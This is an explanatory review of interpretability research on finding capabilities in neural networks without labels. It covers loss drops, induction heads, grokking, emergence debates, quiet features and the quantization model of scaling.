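# Finding interpretable capabilities in neural networks without labels

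## What it means to find a capability without labels

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Most of this work starts from a skill chosen in advance. For example, a researcher writes test questions for three-digit addition and measures how well the network answers them. A smaller family of methods instead sorts examples into groups by how the network behaves on them, and a person then reads through a group to work out what its examples have in common.

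A capability (or skill) is something a model can do on a recognisable class of inputs, such as carrying a digit in addition. A label is a human-supplied category for the skill or concept an example involves. This definition of a capability is loose, and the field's own definitions are no tighter. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes skills as reusable abilities that contribute to predictions across examples, and warns that a jump in performance on a task cannot show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones.

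### Loss, gradients and curvature

Most of the studies concern language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The next token does not count as a label here because it comes from the text itself. A label would be a person's note that, for example, the 7 in a worked sum is a case of carrying.

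The usual measure of training progress is the average of these losses over many examples. "Exact loss" here means this ordinary prediction error of the whole model, on one example or on a dataset. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the average loss as a common measure for AI developers (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss), and OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. From those figures, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The average loss alone doesn't show which capabilities account for the faster decline.

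Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. It then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can also compute the gradient for a single example, which gives the change in parameters that would most quickly improve the model's prediction on that example.

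The gradient describes slope. The Hessian, a square table of second derivatives, describes curvature: how the slope itself changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvectors are special directions in parameter space, each with a number λ (the eigenvalue) that measures the curvature along it. For a small move of length ε along an eigenvector v of length one, with gradient g,

L(θ + εv) ≈ L(θ) + ε(g·v) + ½λε².

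A toy model with two parameters, a and b, has loss ½(100a² + b²). Moving 0.1 along a from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the same distance along b raises it by 0.005. The loss curves most along a, so a is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. For a model with 9 million parameters, the Hessian has 81 trillion entries, so researchers multiply it by chosen vectors instead of writing it out, which is enough to find the top few eigenvectors. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method that splits each example's loss along directions taken from these eigenvectors.

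Some methods examine parts of the model as well as its loss. Current language models are mostly transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of their information. A second block in the layer then works on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mainly moving information between positions, and the second block as often transforming it or retrieving facts. Heads can specialise during training. For instance, induction heads continue a repeated sequence by looking back to what came next the last time it appeared. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers these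 parts produce on a given input.

### Models with a public training history

To follow a capability through training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Many studies use the public checkpoints from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The team trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. They published 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. They trained each size twice, once on the original text and once after removing near-duplicate documents. Within each of these two sets, all the models saw the same data in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain differences between sizes.

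After step 1,000, checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a drop in loss that takes 200 steps appears only as a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. The smallest of the eight models has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440, so methods that need a lot of compute tend to be used only on the smaller ones.

The text comes from the Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which contains 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of it by weight, biomedical papers 14%, one large collection of books 12% and computer code from GitHub about 8%. The rest includes patents, court opinions, film subtitles and Enron corporate emails. A document's source is a coarse sort of human category that records where the text came from but not which skill predicts its next token.

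### Top-down and bottom-up

Top-down work measures a skill chosen in advance. In a typical case, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used Pythia checkpoints to track how well models resolve ambiguous words and how their attention heads behave during training. It used all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter model that was added to the suite later. Another common technique is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a labelled property, such as part of speech, from the model's activations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, lists two well-known problems with probing: the activations may contain the property without the model using it, and a powerful classifier may work out the property itself or memorise the labels.

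Better controls help with both, but all top-down work is still limited to skills that somebody has thought of. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reasons to expect that people will often guess wrong. Image classifiers rely on texture more than people do, recognising an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. A small transformer trained on modular addition, which a person might do with simple carries, had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. A test for carrying would presumably have found nothing in that model.

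Bottom-up work groups the data first and names the groups afterwards. Researchers usually do the grouping with a clustering algorithm, which puts examples together according to a given measure of similarity. For example, if a researcher records the loss on each of 10,000 tokens at 20 checkpoints, each token is represented by a list of 20 numbers, and tokens with similar lists count as similar. Some algorithms require the number of groups in advance, while others look for dense regions and treat the points outside them as outliers. Algorithms of the first kind return the requested number of groups even from pure noise, so finding clusters proves little until someone examines them.

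The methods differ mainly in the signal they compare:

- Loss over time. Examples go together if their losses fall together. Two predictions that need the same skill should improve at the same moment, though two unrelated skills that happen to arrive at once will also end up in one group.
- Gradients. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, group examples whose gradients point in similar directions. If two predictions run through the same part of the network, the reasoning goes, improving them should call for similar changes to its parameters.
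- Activations. Researchers train a sparse dictionary, which splits the activations into many directions with only a few in use at a time. Each direction is a feature, and the examples that activate it strongly form a group.
- Responses to changes in the data. Researchers estimate how strongly each component of the model would respond if one example had slightly more weight in the data, and group examples with similar patterns of response.

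### A smooth curve made of a hundred drops

The average loss usually declines smoothly, which might suggest that there are no separate skills to find. A small calculation shows why that does not follow. Suppose a model must learn 100 skills, each of which matters for one hundredth of the examples. The loss on each skill starts at 1 and ends at 0, and falls along an S-shaped curve:

loss on skill k at step t = 1 / (1 + exp((t − cₖ)/50)).

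The midpoints cₖ lie at steps 50, 150, 250 and so on up to 9,950. Each skill goes from 90% to 10% of its loss in about 220 steps, roughly a fiftieth of the 10,000-step run. The 41st skill has its midpoint at step 4,050:

| Step | Loss on the 41st skill | Average over all 100 skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,900 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4,100 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 4,200 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

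At its steepest, the loss on the 41st skill falls fifty times as fast as the average loss. The average is nearly a straight line, with a slope that varies by about 0.2% through the middle of the run. Even if the model learned the skill in a single step, the average would move by only 0.01, one hundredth of its range, and ordinary variation between batches could easily hide a change that small. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra make the same point with a sum of S-curves. A breakthrough is a sudden fall in loss, on some examples or along some direction in parameter space. A hidden breakthrough is one that happens while the average exact loss is flat.

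Real loss curves fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. Drops can also add up to that shape if many come early and progressively fewer come later. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) studies this theoretically in networks simple enough to analyse, and notes that the number of tasks must be large for the sum to be smooth.

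*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from realistic training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, recorded the loss on individual held-out tokens at successive checkpoints, and fitted an S-curve to each token's loss. The fit gives every token a learning time (the centre of its drop in loss), a sharpness and a size. When the team aligned the tokens by learning time, the drops had much the same shape, but they came at different times in training. One shared drop shape, combined with the distribution of learning times, was enough to reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell. The pattern held across more than 110 runs that varied training length, data and model size, up to 6 billion parameters.

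This supports the picture of many drops, but an S-curve with adjustable sharpness can also fit a fairly gradual decline. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the main learning event, not to claim that loss follows that exact form. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes instead of moments in training, and found that loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than just one. Assuming one drop per token may therefore describe the average well but still fit many individual tokens poorly.

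A smooth average learning curve is not evidence that sudden drops lie beneath it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds that three different mechanisms produce power-law curves of indistinguishable shape: differences between learners, a spread in the sizes of the remaining errors, and a long tail of rare situations. Finding out whether a particular curve contains sudden drops requires examining the components that were averaged.

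### What the groups are for

The first hope is to find skills that nobody thought to test. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

Researchers would also like to know when a capability appears during training. If a dangerous skill can appear after a little more training, failing to find it at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model. Early warning is still mostly a hope. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all demonstrations of it, researchers studied the finished model, worked out what to look for, and then went back through the saved checkpoints.

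Work on choosing training data is further along. Wang and colleagues used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-ranking samples and fewer low-ranking ones. Loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This use doesn't require anyone to name what the favoured tokens have in common.

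### Where labels come back

Most other uses need names, or at least some assurance that a group is real. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Bottom-up methods follow roughly the same steps with data, and researchers can reintroduce human labels at each step.

The first step is to choose settings, such as the number of clusters. The clustering algorithm that Michaud and colleagues used requires this number in advance, and they wrote that the right number was "unclear a priori". They tried many values, and the clusters they display come from a run with 400. Choosing settings doesn't require labels, but a researcher who tries several and keeps the one whose groups look most sensible, or best match known categories, has let human categories shape the result.

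Someone then has to name the groups. Michaud and colleagues read theirs by hand. For English text, Kangaslahti and colleagues started with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which also uses human categories, then read each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre before choosing a name. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description, and a cluster based on such a concept would be easy to mistake for noise.

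Labels enter most openly when researchers check the clusters. Anyone can compute which digits of an addition answer need a carry, so Kangaslahti and colleagues could measure a cluster's homogeneity as the share of its members that involved one. This is a good test of the method, but it covers only skills that somebody could already label, so it can't show whether the method finds skills nobody has thought of. Labels used only for the check don't affect the clusters. But if a researcher has already used carries to choose the settings, a high share of carries in the final clusters is weaker evidence that the method would have found carrying by itself.

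## Sudden drops in the loss, and whether they are real

The first evidence that a network can suddenly acquire a skill came from top-down research. In 2022 and 2023, three teams each studied a visible jump in a training curve and found an accompanying change inside the network. Each team had chosen in advance which skill or mechanism to measure.

### Induction heads

Language models predict late tokens in a passage better than early ones, because they have more text to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning. They measured it as the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th, averaged over many passages, and tracked it as they trained transformers of many sizes. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into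 training, then stayed there. Small and large models ended with about the same gap.

The average loss also fell faster for a while in this window, which shows as a small bump on the curve. This is unusual because the average covers so many kinds of token that, in the team's view, learning a skill like arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on it. The window is also short, and only one or two of Pythia's regular checkpoints would fall inside a window of that length.

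The team suspected induction heads, which they had already found in two-layer models. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the name "Dursleys", tokenised as "D", "urs" and "leys", appears twice in a passage. At each position, the earlier head copies in information about the previous token, so the position of the first "leys" contains information about "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", the later head uses that information to attend to the first "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. To test for induction heads, the researchers gave the models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that no memorised phrase could help. They counted a head as an induction head only if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and made the model more likely to predict that token.

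By this test, induction heads formed in the same window, and individual predictions changed as expected from how induction heads work. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the loss on the end of a repeated "Dursleys" fell sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A new skill can make some predictions worse, and searching only for falling losses would miss those changes.

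Two events in the same window may still have a common cause, and for the large models the team had only 15 points in time. They therefore changed the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position in the text. In the altered models, each head could blend in the key of the preceding token:

new key at position j = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

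where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This gives a single layer what normally takes two. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the jump, now did, and deeper models showed it earlier. The team also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In those built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They ran no such test on the full-size models, where a broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the wider improvement.

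Later work on simpler tasks supports the link. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a sudden fall to near-zero loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional part of parameter space. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length. If other sudden changes also involve only a few directions, examining directions separately could reveal changes that are not visible in the total loss.

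One part of Olsson's analysis needed no labels. The team recorded each model's losses on 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the losses vary most, to plot each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The paths of models with more than one layer turned sharply in the same window. The turn is visible without choosing a skill to look for, but the team needed prior knowledge of induction heads to explain it.

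### Grokking

Grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a model has mastered its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what happens in one case. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

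The finished model places each number at an angle on a circle and adds by rotating. It does this at several frequencies k at once, and scores each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For 100 + 50 the answer is 37, since 150 − 37 = 113, which makes every cosine 1. With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, almost as high as 37's score of 1. But this model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they are weighted equally, 45 scores only about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for 37. When the team deleted these five frequencies from the model's output, performance fell to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly.

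Once the team knew the frequencies, they could compute two progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly before the visible jump, on earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when the model can use only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the model comes to depend on the circular method instead of memory.

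| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The model had therefore learned the general method well before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, removed the model's memorised answers. With enough training data, the long delay disappeared, but the loss still fell sharply on training and test pairs at the same time.

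Both measures depend on frequencies that the team found in the trained model. They are specific to this task, took a lot of manual work, and could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) studies BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. Earlier research had found that some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen's team wanted to know when this pattern appears and whether the model needs it.

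They measured the pattern by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word, according to annotated newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", than to the ungrammatical one, "These patients do respect himself".

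In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention pattern appeared abruptly as the fall began. BLiMP accuracy began to rise a little later, while the loss was still falling, so the single visible drop contained at least two breakthroughs.

The order of events doesn't prove that grammar depends on the attention pattern. Across 25 other BERT runs, models with a stronger pattern were no better at BLiMP. The team therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

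new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations, so labels entered the training itself. The results, averaged over three runs per setting, were:

| Attention pattern | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
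| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the pattern with a penalty throughout training removed both jumps and left the model worse at grammar. This is much stronger evidence than the timing, though the penalty may also have affected something closely tied to the pattern.

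Suppressing the pattern only briefly made the later jump earlier and larger. It also slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think that the pattern competes with another strategy, which relies more on distant words. When the pattern was suppressed, the loss still dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, when the model seems to have learned this other strategy. Ending the suppression during that drop produced the worst models, and ending it much later no longer brought the pattern back. What a model learns early can therefore affect which breakthroughs it goes through later.

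### Are sudden transitions everywhere?

Chen's team also found jumps that the loss curve did not show. They hid a word and gave the model a fixed amount of surrounding text. In the models with the pattern suppressed, performance jumped first for long stretches of text and then for progressively shorter ones, while the average loss declined smoothly. They note that this fits Nanda and Lieberum's (2022) conjecture that "phase transitions are everywhere" and that smooth loss curves are made up of many small ones.

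Nanda reasons from mechanisms whose parts depend on each other. An induction head and the earlier head that supplies it with information about the previous token are each of little use without the other. At first, improving either part hardly lowers the loss, so the gradients are weak. As one part develops, the other becomes more useful, and learning speeds up. In a small model learning five-digit addition, Nanda found a separate drop for each of the six digits of the answer. Michaud and colleagues used a related idea in a theory of scaling in which models learn indivisible units called quanta.

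Researchers often call any such drop a phase transition, but in physics the term refers only to a point where some property of a system changes non-smoothly in the limit of infinite size. Finite systems change smoothly, over a range that narrows as the system grows. An S-shaped loss curve has no such point. A drop that takes 200 steps looks sudden on a plot of 100,000 steps and gradual on a plot of 200. To show a phase transition in the strict sense, researchers would need to train larger and larger systems and find that the drop keeps narrowing.

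None of the three studies does this. Chen and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measured quantity and Δ a chosen interval. This finds the sharpest bend upwards, but it returns an answer for smooth curves too. "Breakthrough" is the safer word, since it claims only that the change was fast compared with the rest of training.

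### Does the choice of metric create the jumps?

Researchers also debate whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps might come from how researchers score answers. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

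Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer, and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Probability of each digit | Loss per digit | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would see almost no change until the model got most digits right, and then a rapid rise.

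The objection is weaker for the drops during training. Olsson's bump and Nanda's fall in test loss are changes in the loss itself. Chen's team checked their two scores by replacing them with continuous versions, the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and both still jumped.

A continuous score also does not always show whether a sudden change with model size is real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything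 about the questions. The paper argues that abilities appear once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain every case either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer's group found that 8% of the most abrupt datasets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained abrupt. The choice of metric can create an apparent jump, so anyone reporting one needs to check a continuous measure, but this objection doesn't show that jumps in the loss are artifacts.

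### Chance differences between runs

Zhao's team argued that a jump between two model sizes might also reflect luck, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. The team trained 200 transformers of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters among other things. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

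At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer sums and those that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the average rose more gradually. Some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others a sudden jump, depending on whether successive models came from the same cluster.

The two clusters remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so they were not a product of the metric. Similar clusters appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most models failed to produce answers in the required format and scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% accuracy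 expected from guessing. Above 20%, they all performed at about that level or better. The models' losses on the questions also formed two clusters at 10%, while their losses on the training data formed a single smooth hump.

Under this account, a jump between sizes can be partly due to chance in sampling, but the difference between the clusters is real. Zhao and colleagues write that each model has either firmly learned a concept or has not. They also found a real threshold at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where the successful cluster abruptly appeared, at sizes well below those where most models succeeded.

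These experiments compare finished models rather than moments within a run, so they don't show that drops during training are accidents. Nanda's five runs all grokked, and Chen's three all showed the syntax jump at a similar time, although these are small samples. A skill found by clustering in one run may still be absent from another run with the same data and settings, so examples that group together in one model need checking in several.

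### Optimiser settings

The drops might also result from poor training settings. Barez and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues, who could induce or remove grokking by controlling the size of the initial parameters. Chen's team concede that their breakthroughs might vanish with the right architecture and optimiser. They cite research on unstable training, including a study in which Hu and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models to training runs.

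If the optimiser suddenly took longer steps, ordinary progress would look abrupt on a plot against step count. Chen's team tested for this by replotting their curves against the size of the parameters, their distance from the starting point and the total distance they had travelled, and the jumps remained. Olsson's team found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that matched their window.

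Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested the settings more directly. They trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network, and searched over model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates for each amount of computation. In the best runs, six of the tasks still showed a clear slow phase followed by a fast one. This makes poorly chosen settings an unlikely explanation, but the search covered only two batch sizes, four peak learning rates and one type of optimiser, so a better optimiser might still smooth the curves.

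The timing of a drop, at least, depends on the setup. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that the slow learning of attention was a main cause of plateaus in small transformers, and that intervening on attention substantially changed how long they lasted. Olsson's altered keys also made the jump happen earlier. A drop can therefore be a real change in the model even if the skill doesn't always appear at the same point in training.

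### Learning behind a flat curve

A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. The clearest theoretical case is sparse parity, which Barak and colleagues studied in 2022. The network must predict whether a few bits in a string contain an odd number of ones, with no indication of which bits matter. If the answer depends on three bits, a prediction based on only two of them is no better than a guess, because the third can always flip the result. Finding some of the bits therefore barely lowers the loss. Yet Barak and colleagues found a measure of the network's weights that, according to Naidu and colleagues, improved continuously throughout training, including before performance did.

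Gopalani and Hu found that transformers often learn an interpretable partial solution during such plateaus, while their outputs become repetitive and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. The repetition and near-parallel representations also appeared early in the training of full language models, including Pythia.

Naidu's team looked for specific intermediate results. For binary addition, they trained simple probes to read the carry from the model's activations, and compared them with probes on the same network with random weights. For the early digits, the probes could read the carry before the loss dropped. The team call such intermediate results quiet features. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, they found the queue of points still to visit.

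To check that the model used this information, the team removed it. A probe with weights w and offset b is undecided when w·x + b = 0, and the smallest change to the activations x that achieves this is

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)w.

They compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing a random direction:

| Task | Information removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss with random direction removed |
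| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of first number | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| 32-bit addition | Next bit of first number | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Most removals did far more damage than a random one, but removing the next input bit made no difference in 16-bit addition. The addition models had already mastered the task, since their starting losses were near zero. The experiment is good evidence that a trained model uses these features, but weaker evidence about what they contributed during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the models switched to another representation, though the team did not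 investigate this.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park and colleagues found another kind of hidden learning in image-generating models. They followed training in a "concept space", with one axis for each independent concept in the data, such as colour or size. At certain points, the model's path through this space turned suddenly. From then on, they could make the model manipulate a concept by intervening on its internal representations, even though ordinary prompts could not yet do so. A test that relied on prompts would therefore have detected the capability only some time after the model learned it.

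Quiet features can form gradually while the loss barely moves on any example, unlike the hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues look for. Grouping examples by their loss curves therefore cannot detect quiet features while they are forming. Naidu's team could find the carry because they already knew how addition works.

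## Clustering examples by gradient: the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues cluster examples by gradient, using one finished model rather than its training history. The method came out of a theory of scaling. As models get larger or train on more data, their average loss falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling of model size or data removes about the same fraction of the loss. They wanted a single explanation for this steady decline and for the abilities that seem to appear suddenly at some size.

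### The quantization hypothesis

They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they named quanta after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. (In machine learning, "quantization" usually means storing parameters at lower precision, which has nothing to do with this theory.) The hypothesis has three parts:

- Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
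- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives the list a natural order. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so a bigger model or a longer run simply gets further down the list.
- The frequency with which predictions use each quantum follows a power law.

The last part resembles Zipf's law, under which a few words account for much of any text and most words are rare. If k is a quantum's position on the list, the share of examples that need it is

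pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

### From frequencies to a scaling law

Suppose each example needs exactly one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the example from b to a. A model with the first n quanta still has loss b on every example that needs a later one. Its average loss is therefore

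L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The excess loss above a falls as n^−α. The average is again a smooth sum of many drops, but here each drop is smaller than the one before.

The number of quanta depends on the resources available. If each one takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C of them, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, the team assumed that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that involve quantum k, so learning stops at the quantum where D·pₙ = τ. This gives

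n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and an excess loss that falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Training time has the same exponent as data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters and 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, for data. A model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, which cuts the excess loss to 40% of its previous value. Ten times as much data increases the number of quanta learned by a factor of only about 5.2 and cuts the excess loss to 52%, because later quanta are rarer and it takes a larger dataset to reach the minimum number of examples for each.

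The derivation doesn't depend much on every quantum reducing the loss by the same amount. If the starting loss is higher for rarer quanta, the result is still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

### A dataset with known skills

To test the theory, the team combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task into one dataset, called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits the network must check for an odd or even number of ones. For example, if control bit 2 is on and its subtask uses task bits 4, 17 and 60, with values 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

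The team trained networks with a single hidden layer. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, mostly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared when the team varied the width of the network from 10 to 500 neurons, or the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each subtask had a rough threshold of width or data below which networks didn't learn it.

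The exponents matched less well. Loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, against a predicted 0.29. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask grew as p^−0.81 rather than the expected p^−1, so rare subtasks took less extra time. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The list also stops at 500 subtasks, which probably makes the curve steeper near the end.

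*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds the same weakness more generally. The quanta model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and the two exponents are equal. It considers this closer to published scaling results but doesn't claim that the Domino model describes scaling fully.

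Multitask sparse parity shows that many sudden drops in loss can produce a smooth power law. It can't show that natural text works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

For natural text, Michaud's team measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Across the six smallest, the average loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 6%. The largest model was off the curve, and the team left it out of the fit.

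On sparse parity, a network has either solved a subtask or not, so the losses fall into two groups, but the losses on text did not split this way. Values near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between about 3% and 0.1%.

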